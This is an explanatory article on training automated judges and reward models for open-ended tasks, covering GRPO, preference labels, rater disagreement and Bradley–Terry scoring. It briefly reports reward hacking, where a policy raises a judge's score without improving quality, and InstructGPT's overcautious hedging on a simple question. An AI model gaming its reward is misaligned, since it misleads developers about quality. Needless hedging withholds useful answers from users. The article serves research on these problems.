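# Training judges for tasks without verifiable correctness

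## Checkable tasks, uncheckable tasks and the role of a judge

Large language models first learn to continue text by training on very large collections of it. Developers then train them further to do what people want. Much of this later stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A short program can compute the score for some tasks, but no such program exists for much of what people ask of these models. For those tasks, developers use a judge, meaning any automated system that scores or compares outputs. A judge is usually a language model or built from one.

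Suppose a model solves 3x + 5 = 20, writes a 1,000-word story about a lighthouse keeper, and replies to someone who asks whether to worry about a new kind of headache.

| Output | What a rule can check | What a rule cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Solved equation | Whether the final answer is 5 | Whether the working would help a pupil who is stuck |
| Short story | The word count; whether the word "lighthouse" appears | Whether the ending follows from the beginning; whether anyone would want to read it |
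| Medical reply | The language; whether it contains "see a doctor" | Whether the advice suits this person; whether a warning is missing |

The rule covers nearly everything the user cares about in the equation, but very little in the story or the medical reply. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, call a task verifiable when correctness can be measured objectively against a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with creativity. The medical reply fits neither definition well. Whether the advice would hurt someone is hardly a matter of taste, but there is no fixed procedure for determining this from the text.

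A score from such a procedure is a verifiable reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a well-known example. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, and a rule compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The only other reward was for putting the model's reasoning between the right tags, which was also checked by a rule.

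### Why checks of separate sentences do not add up

Checking a story or a medical reply sentence by sentence cannot settle its global properties, which are qualities of a whole output in its context, such as safety, style or coherence. A story with forty similes in two pages has a fault of style even if each simile would be fine alone. Safety depends on who is asking. The lethal dose of a drug is ordinary information in a reply to a pharmacist but dangerous in a reply to someone who has just described wanting to die.

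Medical advice is also hard to judge because the most serious error may be an omission. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases in which doctors had written to specialists for advice, and a panel of physicians rated 4,249 possible actions in those cases. Across 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools, following the advice risked severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and a checker that reviews a reply sentence by sentence could miss all of them.

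Checking each sentence separately can miss incoherence, because the fault may lie in how sentences fit together. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects contradictions from machine-written fiction. In one, a hospital file gives a patient's name as Michael Johnson while the patient's identity card says Robert Wilson, though either sentence would pass alone. The order of true statements can also mislead. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a model split summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffle the events, and retell them as if they had happened in the new order. In their illustration, Mike's violence comes before the breakup and before Amy goes out with John. The shuffled version makes her outing look like the cause of the violence, although no individual statement is false.

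Zheng and colleagues then measured how well automatic checkers distinguished the honest summaries from the shuffled ones, on a scale where 50 is chance. A method that verifies one fact at a time scored 50.45 using GPT-4o mini. The same model scored 64.23 when it judged the whole summary at once, the best result among existing methods. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the 64.23 is probably out of date. Stronger models are less likely to improve the fact-by-fact score, because splitting a text into separate facts discards their order before any model evaluates them.

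Reasoning can go wrong in this way even when the question has a known answer. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) had annotators review 2,598 answers to questions that require several facts from supplied documents. One question asked which of two films had the director who was born first. The model correctly identified both directors and their birth years, concluded that Norman Jewison was the elder, and then named the other director's film. The annotators found 145 answers that failed even though every step was supported. Three checkers that compare claims with evidence caught at most 11.0% of these answers, at a setting that passed at least 95% of the sound ones. At the same setting, they caught up to 40.8% of the answers that contained an unsupported step. Chu and colleagues also tried a judge that assessed only whether the reasoning pursued the question,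 and another that assessed only whether it led to the stated answer. Each caught about 42% of the 145, far more than the checkers did but still less than half.

Giving a judge the whole text does not guarantee a good verdict either. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports that when a judge reads stories of 50,000 to 100,000 words, the number of contradictions it finds grows far more slowly than the story. For one writing system, the error rate per word appeared to fall by roughly 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again between 50,000 and 100,000. This happened because the judge missed more of the errors in longer stories, not because the writing improved.

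### Mixed cases

Most real outputs have some parts that a rule can check and some that it can't. A mathematical solution can reach the right number and still be very hard to read. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first model from the project, only on rule-based rewards. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance. This reward covers one countable part of readability but doesn't measure whether the explanation is clear. The problem is worse in longer proofs, because sections that each look plausible can still fail together. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a system of many AI agents for mathematical research, lists some of these failures: notation becomes inconsistent between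 sections, a case is missing, or the conclusion doesn't match the original problem.

Some aspects of fiction can be checked too. Li and colleagues asked for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and GPT-5 with reasoning both averaged 0.09 detected contradictions per story, but GPT-4o's stories averaged 1,241 words and GPT-5's averaged 9,050. Contradictions per story doesn't account for that difference in length, which a word counter can easily check. So it makes sense to use rules for whatever they can settle and leave the rest to a judge.

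### From scores to a better model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and each output it produces for a prompt during training is called a rollout. At each step, the policy writes several rollouts for each prompt in a batch, and a rule or a judge scores each rollout. The training procedure then adjusts the policy's parameters to make outputs like the better rollouts more probable and outputs like the worse ones less probable. This repeats with the next batch of prompts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 512 rollouts per step (16 for each of 32 questions).

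The step from scores to adjustments needs a standard of comparison, since a 7 out of 10 is good news on a hard prompt and bad news on an easy one. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict what score to expect, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. Researchers at DeepSeek removed it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same prompt. If $r_i$ is the score of rollout $i$, its advantage is

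$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

Say a judge gives four stories 3, 5, 5 and 7 points. The mean is 5, so the differences from it are −2, 0, 0 and 2. Their squares are 4, 0, 0 and 4. Dividing the sum of the squares by the group size, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), gives 2, and the square root of 2 is about 1.41. Dividing each difference by this number gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update pushes the policy towards the story with 7 points and away from the story with 3, while the two stories with 5 points don't contribute to the push. GRPO keeps the change small by removing the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio, and by adding a penalty that grows as the policy drifts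 from a reference copy of itself.

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage. All 7 of the story's points may come from its last paragraph, but the update reinforces its dull opening just as much. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) describes a related loss, in which ordinary training discards any detailed remarks the judge wrote on strengths and failures and keeps only the score.

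Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between scores, which matters more with a judge than with a rule. If the four scores were 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, the advantages would be exactly the same as before. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the bias for checkable questions, where prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong receive extra weight. The small spread on those prompts still reflects a real difference between right and wrong answers. With a judge, a tenth of a point may well be noise, but GRPO gives it the same weight as a large difference. Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean and skip the division.

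### Scoring one output or comparing two

The judge in the example above was pointwise, meaning that it scored each story alone. A pairwise judge sees two outputs and chooses between them. GRPO needs one number per rollout, so the pairwise choices have to be turned into numbers, most simply by counting wins. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) rewards each rollout with the share of the other rollouts that it beats. With four stories in a clear order, the rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Only the order affects the rewards, so a generous judge and a harsh one give the same result, and the average reward stays at one half however good the policy becomes. The drawback is the number of comparisons, which is 6 for four rollouts and 28 for eight.

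The benefit of pairwise choices over pointwise scores seems to depend on the task. In short fiction, a small model that Motwani and colleagues trained with pairwise choices won 73.9% of comparisons against its untrained version, as judged by GPT-5.2. Training with pointwise scores gave 55.7%. On health questions the two methods were close, with gains of 14.6% for pairwise choices and 13.4% for pointwise scores. Their explanation is that a judge can tell fairly well from a single reply whether it lists all the side effects of a treatment, while "does the story have a clear plot structure?" is easier to answer with another story for comparison.

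DeepSeek used both approaches, training a helpfulness judge on 66,000 pairs of responses and a safety judge on 106,000 prompts whose responses were labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Safety might call for a pointwise verdict because the better of two responses can still be dangerous.

### How judges came back

This field used judges before it used verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) dates from 2017, and OpenAI's InstructGPT made it well known in 2022. In RLHF, people compare outputs, a judge learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains against the judge. When DeepSeek trained models on mathematics and code, it left learned judges out of the reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure. It used rules instead, which kept working over thousands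 of training steps, and the results were good enough that many other groups adopted the approach.

Many tasks have no answer that a rule can check. Motwani and colleagues cite an estimate that 56.4% of actual use is open-ended (creative writing, advice, brainstorming, explanations). DeepSeek named writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build, and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage. A survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describes learned judges as the way to extend feedback to such tasks, but warns that their scores remain proxies. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) aims to give open-ended writing a reward as reliable as the ones for mathematics. Using a judge doesn't require changing the training loop. *POLARIS* (2026), a recipe for training a small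 model to write long stories, replaces the rule with a strong language model that scores the stories at each GRPO step.

### Why a judge might work at all

A model could learn to write better stories from a judge that can't write them either. The usual explanation is that recognizing a good output can be easier than producing one. Many readers can tell which of two stories is better, even if they could have written neither. A reader only has to assess what is on the page, without searching through an enormous number of possible stories for one that is both good and new. Motwani and colleagues argue that this holds even when the judge and writer are the same model, and their tests on short fiction support it.

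Motwani and colleagues also show what the advantage depends on. If the policy writes two stories and the judge picks one, the expected gain over picking at random is the average difference in quality between the two, multiplied by how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50% (with accuracy counting for more where the difference is large). If the stories differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge finds the better one 70% of the time, the gain is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. The researchers prove that average quality rises in proportion to this gain for an idealized and very small training step towards the outputs that win such comparisons, but they don't offer this as a guarantee for real training runs. The formula implies that the gain disappears if the policy's outputs become too alike or the judge can no longer tell them apart. It turns negative if the policy finds outputs that the judge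 overrates.

The argument from search is most convincing when the text given to the judge contains everything it needs. It is less convincing for omissions. To notice that a medical reply leaves out an urgent test, a judge has to think of the test itself, which is much the same work as writing a good reply. One remedy is to have experts list in advance what a good reply should contain. For HealthBench, a set of health conversations that *Medmarks* (2026) includes among its medical benchmarks, 262 physicians did this for each conversation, writing 48,562 criteria in all. The judge then only has to decide whether the reply contains a given item.

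## Preference data and how far people agree

HealthBench records physicians' judgment as written criteria. Most judges learn from preference pairs, which carry much less information. Each pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label marking the better one. The labels often come from people following someone else's instructions, and in the best-known study those people disagreed about a quarter of the time.

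### How raters produce a label

OpenAI's InstructGPT project is the classic example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. The company chose them with a test of how well they spotted harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. Contractors ranked between 4 and 9 outputs for each prompt. Ranking 4 outputs yields 6 pairs and ranking 9 yields 36, so this method collects comparisons efficiently, though pairs from the same ranking give a judge much of the same information.

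The instructions affected the labels too. For the training data, OpenAI put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm when the two conflicted. For the final evaluation, it asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so one person could correctly label the same pair in opposite ways under the two sets of instructions. OpenAI also told raters to reward replies that admit uncertainty. Its researchers suspect this taught the model to hedge. When they asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

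The procedure has become more elaborate since then. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA gathered from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Each rater reads the conversation so far and two replies from different models. The rater scores each reply on correctness, coherence and overall helpfulness, among other things, then compares them on a six-point scale, from the first reply being much better to the second being much better. Raters can't choose a tie, but they can mark both replies as invalid. They justify their choice in 10 to 50 words, and may search the web but not consult a language model. Three to five people label each pair.

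A judge's training data often records only which reply in a pair won, and leaves out how strong the preference was, the reason for it and how many raters disagreed. The missing reason matters because a judge can pick the right reply for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' written critiques with those of human raters, and found that 20–30% of the judges' correct choices came with a flawed critique. One judge correctly preferred an answer about the causes of the French Revolution, but praised its structure and called both answers factually correct, whereas the human rater had rejected the other answer for its historical errors. Because the test took the human critique as the standard, some critiques counted as flawed may have made a fair point that the rater left out. Written critiques are expensive to collect,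 and most datasets don't have them.

### Where labels come from

| Source of labels | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hired crowd raters | Hourly pay | Inattention, guesses outside their knowledge, effects of the order of replies |
| Domain experts | Higher pay, slower recruitment | Small pools, professional standards that users may not share |
| Users' votes and thumbs | Almost nothing per vote once a service is running | Reactions to style and speed, no shared instructions |
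| Other language models | Computing time | The labeling model's own biases, repeated across millions of pairs |

Almost any research group can afford crowd work. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared how people rate spoken and written replies, recruited 106 people at $12 an hour. Twelve failed an attention check, and raters slightly favoured whichever reply came second. Such order effects can be small; in HelpSteer3, the average preference between the first and second replies was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3.

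Wang and colleagues required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for other languages. Raters from the company that handled general, science and code questions mostly called one reply "better", while raters from the company that handled other languages mostly chose a tie or something close to it. The researchers suggest that the first company may have trained its staff to give firmer verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If the first explanation is right, the strength of a preference depends partly on which company employed the rater. The raters also skipped requests for unsafe content, for medical, legal or financial advice, and for texts of more than 2,000 words, so a judge trained on this dataset alone would have little training on safety or long fiction.

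Users know what they wanted, whereas hired raters have to guess. But users vote without instructions and for any reason they like. *compar:IA* (2026), about a French government site that collects people's preferences between language models, warns that style and reply speed can sway votes. A thumbs-up is even harder to use, because it rates one reply without showing whether another would have been better. Votes can be plentiful, though, and *LitBench* turned Reddit votes on short stories into preference pairs.

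Language models can label pairs far faster than people can. GPT-4 labeled two widely used datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 86.0% on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, well behind the best judges trained on human labels. It also favored its own replies and those of models trained to write like it. Current models are much stronger, so that score is out of date. The favoritism is a more lasting concern, because collecting more labels from the same model doesn't average out its bias. Model labels are also common in safety work, where Constitutional AI has a model compare outputs against written principles.

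### Filtering the labels

HelpSteer3 discarded any pair that at least one rater had marked as invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three labels that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those differed by more than two points. It averaged the three labels and rounded the result, and did not train judges on ties. After these steps, agreement measured by weighted kappa was 0.89, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

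That figure describes the cleaned dataset and is a much weaker guide to how far people agree. If five raters chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three would always give the same answer, so keeping the three that agree best would produce perfect agreement from random choices. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer3's six-step scale, but it still inflates agreement. The filter also removes pairs on which people sincerely differ. Wang and colleagues say they excluded large disagreements partly because such tasks seemed "overly subjective".

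In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered on a much larger scale. They started with 40 million public pairs, over 99% of which contained text from language models, and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small "gold" set. Language models then labeled a larger "silver" set, using up to eight similar gold pairs as examples. The researchers trained a judge on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and looked for more pairs like those it got wrong. They repeated this eight times and collected about a million pairs. The second stage was automatic. It kept a pair if the original label agreed with a judge trained on the gold labels and also with either the labeling models or the best judge from the first stage.

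Filtering mattered more than quantity. In an early version, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the starting judge, while adding filtered pairs kept improving it. Reversing the labels of the 14 million rejected pairs and adding them back raised the average score on seven tests from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the original labels must have been wrong.

Liu and colleagues also found that filtering by language models alone raised a judge's average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The human advantage depended heavily on working conditions. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two replies improved the judge by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when people also had notes on what a good reply to that prompt should contain, and 3.2 when they had search engines, language models and a detailed protocol as well. An unaided person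 was therefore only slightly more useful than a model, and much of the value of "human" labels came from having the time and tools to check facts.

### How often raters agree

In the InstructGPT study, two raters chose the same output 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A second group of raters, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. More than half of the prompts asked for open-ended text or brainstorming, so these figures mostly measure agreement about some form of writing.

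People agree much less often on difficult comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study, reports that its researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons with each other, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that rise may be due to politeness, but it suggests that many disagreements arose because one person had missed something or because nobody had settled the criteria.

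Liu and colleagues report more recent figures for objective and subjective pairs. For labels made by people alone, human agreement was 81% on objective pairs and 76% on subjective ones. For labels made by language models alone, it was 75% and 63%, and for the combined procedure it was 93% and 84%. The subjective pairs are closer to creative writing, although creative writing made up only 4.1% of the collection. The models' weak result on subjective pairs suggests that using them alone as a cheap way to label stories may be unreliable, but the models used are now more than a year old.

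### The noise ceiling

Disagreement between raters limits how well any judge can score. Suppose that each rater independently picks the majority's choice with probability $q$. Two raters agree if both pick it or if neither does:

$$P(\text{agree}) = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Setting this to 0.73 gives $2q^2 - 2q + 0.27 = 0$, so $q = (1 + \sqrt{0.46})/2 \approx 0.84$. A perfect judge, one that always picks the majority's choice, would match only about 84% of single labels, and the other 16% would look like mistakes by the judge.

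In the summarization study, raters agreed with each other, and with the researchers, 72% of the time. Under this simple model, if $q$ is the same for everyone, the majority vote of three raters should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. The observed figure was 77%.

The ceiling may be lower than 84%, because $q$ varies from pair to pair. Suppose, at the extreme, that all raters agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. Two raters then agree on 46% + 27% = 73% of pairs, the same as before. But a perfect judge now also matches only 73% of single labels, because it can't predict the random choices. With 73% agreement between raters, the ceiling is therefore between 73% and 84%.

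This makes accuracy figures hard to interpret. InstructGPT's judge matched 72.4% of the labels from raters who had supplied its training data, and 69.6% from raters who had not. That leaves plenty of room to improve if the ceiling is 84%, but almost none on its own raters if the ceiling is 73%. Collecting several labels per test pair helps to show which ceiling applies. If $q$ is 0.84 on every pair, the majority of three raters matches the true majority's choice 93% of the time, and the majority of five matches it 97% of the time. On the coin-toss pairs, extra raters only confirm that there is no majority preference.

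### Error or a real difference

The formula treats all disagreement with the majority as noise. That is reasonable for a question about the boiling point of water, but less so for safety, where the people who see a danger may be the ones exposed to it.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, studied how far people agree on whether a chatbot conversation is safe. They recruited 123 people in the United States, spread across ethnic groups, ages and genders, and had all of them rate the same 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. After they removed 19 raters for careless work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, each conversation had 104 ratings, compared with the typical 3 to 5. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure".

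*SimBench* (2025) reproduces an item from a companion set of 990 conversations rated by people in the United States and India. The user confirms that everything is fine, and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters were asked whether this was unsafe for any reason. One person might find it considerate and another might find it a worrying thing to write to someone who could be in distress, and neither would be obviously mistaken.

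Aroyo and colleagues also had safety experts label the 350 conversations. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. Random mistakes by individual raters should largely cancel out among 104 people, and they wouldn't be so lopsided. More likely, the experts, who write the rating guidelines, applied a stricter or better informed standard. The comparison shows that hiring more crowd raters would not have reproduced the experts' labels, but it can't show which standard is right.

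Agreement also differed between groups. On two measures, white raters agreed with one another most and multiracial raters least, while on a third, Latine raters agreed most. The researchers say more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error and badly designed tasks.

One way to test a preference label is to ask the same person again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, take this idea from survey research, where people often answer questions they have no opinion on. Someone who scores the same routine greeting very differently on different days has no preference to measure, so those labels deserve little weight. Other raters form a preference on the spot, so their answers change with the wording or the order of the replies. Their labels carry some information, but less than labels that reflect a stable view.

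Repeating a question doesn't reveal whether raters interpret it differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, so both can answer consistently and still disagree. Clearer instructions could fix that, but they won't settle a disagreement between people who understand the question the same way and hold different values.

In tests on two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction, so their errors did not cancel out. But filtering out inconsistent raters could exclude not only careless people but also those whose answers depend on context, who may have good reasons for varying them.

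### One label or the whole spread

The case for a single pooled label is mostly practical. GRPO needs one number per rollout, and a chatbot has to give one reply. Pooling averages out random errors, and on factual questions the minority is often wrong. On a fixed budget, collecting five labels per pair also means labeling a fifth as many pairs.

The case for keeping the spread of ratings is that very different sets of ratings can have the same average. Suppose ten people rate the safety of a reply from 0 to 10. If all ten give it 7, the average is 7. If seven give it 10 and three give it 0, the average is also 7, but three people think the reply is dangerous. A majority label has the same problem, because it is the same for a 3–2 split and a 5–0 vote.

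A judge can learn how much raters disagree if the data record it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a judge that predicts both an average score and a standard deviation. It was trained on four public datasets with several labels per pair, using the share of raters who preferred each reply instead of a single winner. A developer could then treat a reply with a high but contested score more cautiously than one that nearly everyone likes. However, *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences lose the diversity if they end by selecting one acceptable answer as the target.

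Keeping the spread of ratings also doesn't show why raters disagreed. Three zeros from inattentive raters look the same as three zeros from people who saw a real danger, so the consistency checks have to come first. Publishing each rater's label still seems clearly better than publishing only the average, because users of the data can pool the labels themselves but can't recover them from a mean. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing individual labels, and notes that HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, was first released with only average scores and added the individual ones later.

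### Typicality bias

Adding raters helps when their errors differ, but it doesn't correct a bias that most people share, and a shared bias makes agreement look better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have encountered before, and that text seems truer and better when it is easy to process.

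To measure this, the researchers needed a number for how familiar a text is. They used the probability that a base model, meaning one trained only to continue text, assigns to it. They then modeled the raters' score as

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $r_{\text{true}}$ its real quality, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the base model's probability for it, and $\epsilon$ noise. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters favor the more typical of two equally good replies.

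The test used HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Zhang and colleagues selected 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness scores. The reply that was more probable under a base model got the higher helpfulness score more often than chance. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised a reply's chance of getting the higher helpfulness score by 17 to 19 percentage points.

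On four further datasets, the preferred reply was also the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. This is weaker evidence about people because the pairs were not matched for correctness and GPT-4 provided the labels for one of the four datasets.

When two replies are equally correct, the more typical one may still be clearer or better organized, and a rater who prefers it for that reason isn't biased. The estimate of $\alpha$ therefore probably reflects both a fair preference for readable prose and a prejudice against the unusual. The distinction may hardly matter for technical explanations, but it can matter in fiction, where an unexpected sentence can be the best one on the page.

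Even a small leaning can have a large effect once a policy trains on it. For an idealized form of RLHF, Zhang and colleagues show that, among equally good replies, the trained policy's probabilities are proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the leaning and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2, and training changes the probabilities to about 78%, 20% and 2%. A weaker penalty concentrates them further. In one example from the paper, five separate requests for a joke about cars all produced the same joke about a flat tire.

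## Reward models that give a single score

A scalar reward model is a judge that reads a prompt and an output and returns one number, with no explanation. GRPO needs only that number, but the judge is trained on preference pairs, so its scale of quality has to be inferred from labels that only record which output was preferred.

### From a text to a number

A reward model that gives a single score starts as an ordinary trained language model. At each token, the language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and a final layer normally turns that list into probabilities for the next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that developers replace this layer with one that returns a single number. The new layer multiplies each entry of the last token's hidden state by a learned weight and sums the results. It uses the last token because the model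 has processed the whole prompt and output only at that point. These judges range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

No rater ever supplies the correct number, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two outputs, and $\sigma$ converts the gap between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Training looks for scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing this loss over all pairs:

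$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the judge gives story A a score of 2 and story B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 0.73. If the rater preferred A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the rater preferred B, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31.

The strength of the correction is one minus the probability that the judge gave to the recorded winner. With a gap of 1, that is 0.27 when the label agrees with the judge and 0.73 when it doesn't. With a gap of 4, it is 0.02 or 0.98. A label that agrees with a confident judge therefore changes it very little, while a wrong label on an obvious pair produces nearly the largest possible correction. This may partly explain why filtering helped Skywork's judges so much.

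OpenAI trained its summarization judge with this loss in 2020 and used it again for InstructGPT. It is still the standard choice.

### What the score does not mean

If reply A scores 1 point higher than reply B, the judge predicts that about 73% of raters would choose A. If 95% of raters prefer a clean reply to the same reply with a typo, the gap is 2.9. Two very different stories that divide readers evenly have a gap of 0. The gap reflects how consistently people choose one reply over the other, and is a poor measure of how much the difference matters. If only a few raters notice that a medical reply lacks an urgent warning, the gap will be small however much harm the omission could do.

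A reward model's scores for different prompts aren't comparable, because its training loss depends only on the difference between scores for the same prompt. Suppose two replies about a headache score 2 and 1, and two stories also score 2 and 1. Adding 10 to both headache scores gives 12 and 11, but the gap is still 1, so the loss is the same. More generally, any number $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the loss can't determine it (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026, *Poolwise*). GRPO is unaffected because it subtracts the average score of replies to the same prompt. But these offsets can distort the result when a developer keeps the best-scoring 30% of a dataset or blocks every reply below a fixed score. OpenAI's summarization project shifted its judge's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, but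 applying the same shift to every score doesn't remove the offsets between prompts.

In practice, the offsets carry some information about which prompts have better responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and had six scalar judges each select the top 30% of all the responses. The selected responses averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. When the researchers first subtracted each prompt's typical score, which doesn't change the order of responses to the same prompt, the averages fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The offsets are probably informative because the same parameters score every prompt, so what the judge learns about good replies to one prompt carries over to others.

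That information is unreliable, though. In a second dataset, the average human rating hardly varied from prompt to prompt, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the judges' scores. For five of the six judges, a threshold that kept 30% of responses in half of the first dataset kept 46% to 60% in the second dataset. Some of that increase could reflect better responses, but a developer who relied on the threshold would still have kept more responses than expected.

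One possible remedy is to collect comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would determine the prompts' offsets relative to one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't limit comparisons to a single prompt. It also shows that, under certain assumptions, responses to different prompts differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt, which makes the labels more reliable. But a rater would have to decide, for example, whether a good poem is better than decent tax advice, and it isn't clear what a correct answer would be.

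### Cycles

A single score can't represent a cycle of preferences. If people prefer story A to B, B to C, and C to A, the scores would have to satisfy $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$, which is impossible. Such a cycle can arise even if every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank the stories A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three stories the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair.

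The model can also fail when the preferences contain no cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that scores can fit the preferences perfectly if and only if the log-odds of the preferences, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% must prefer A to C. If the real figure is 75%, no set of scores fits perfectly, even though the order is clear. When raters give different amounts of attention to different comparisons, the fitted scores can reverse the ranking the raters would reach after careful thought.

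*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) replaces the single score with a point in two or more dimensions. In the simplest case, three stories are spaced evenly around a circle and each beats the next, so the third beats the first. On data built to contain such cycles, this model was almost always right, while Bradley–Terry judges did no better than guessing.

The gains on ordinary tests are much smaller. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined a normal score with a cyclic part, and its 8-billion-parameter judge improved from 70.10 to 70.95 on RewardBench 2. On most of that test, a judge has to find the one right answer among four, so there is little room for cycles to matter. They could well matter more in fiction, where different readers can each prefer a different answer. Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork-Reward-V2, acknowledge that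 human preferences contain cycles, but they kept the Bradley–Terry model because it is simple and widely used, and relied on filtering to remove contradictory labels.

### Many qualities in one number

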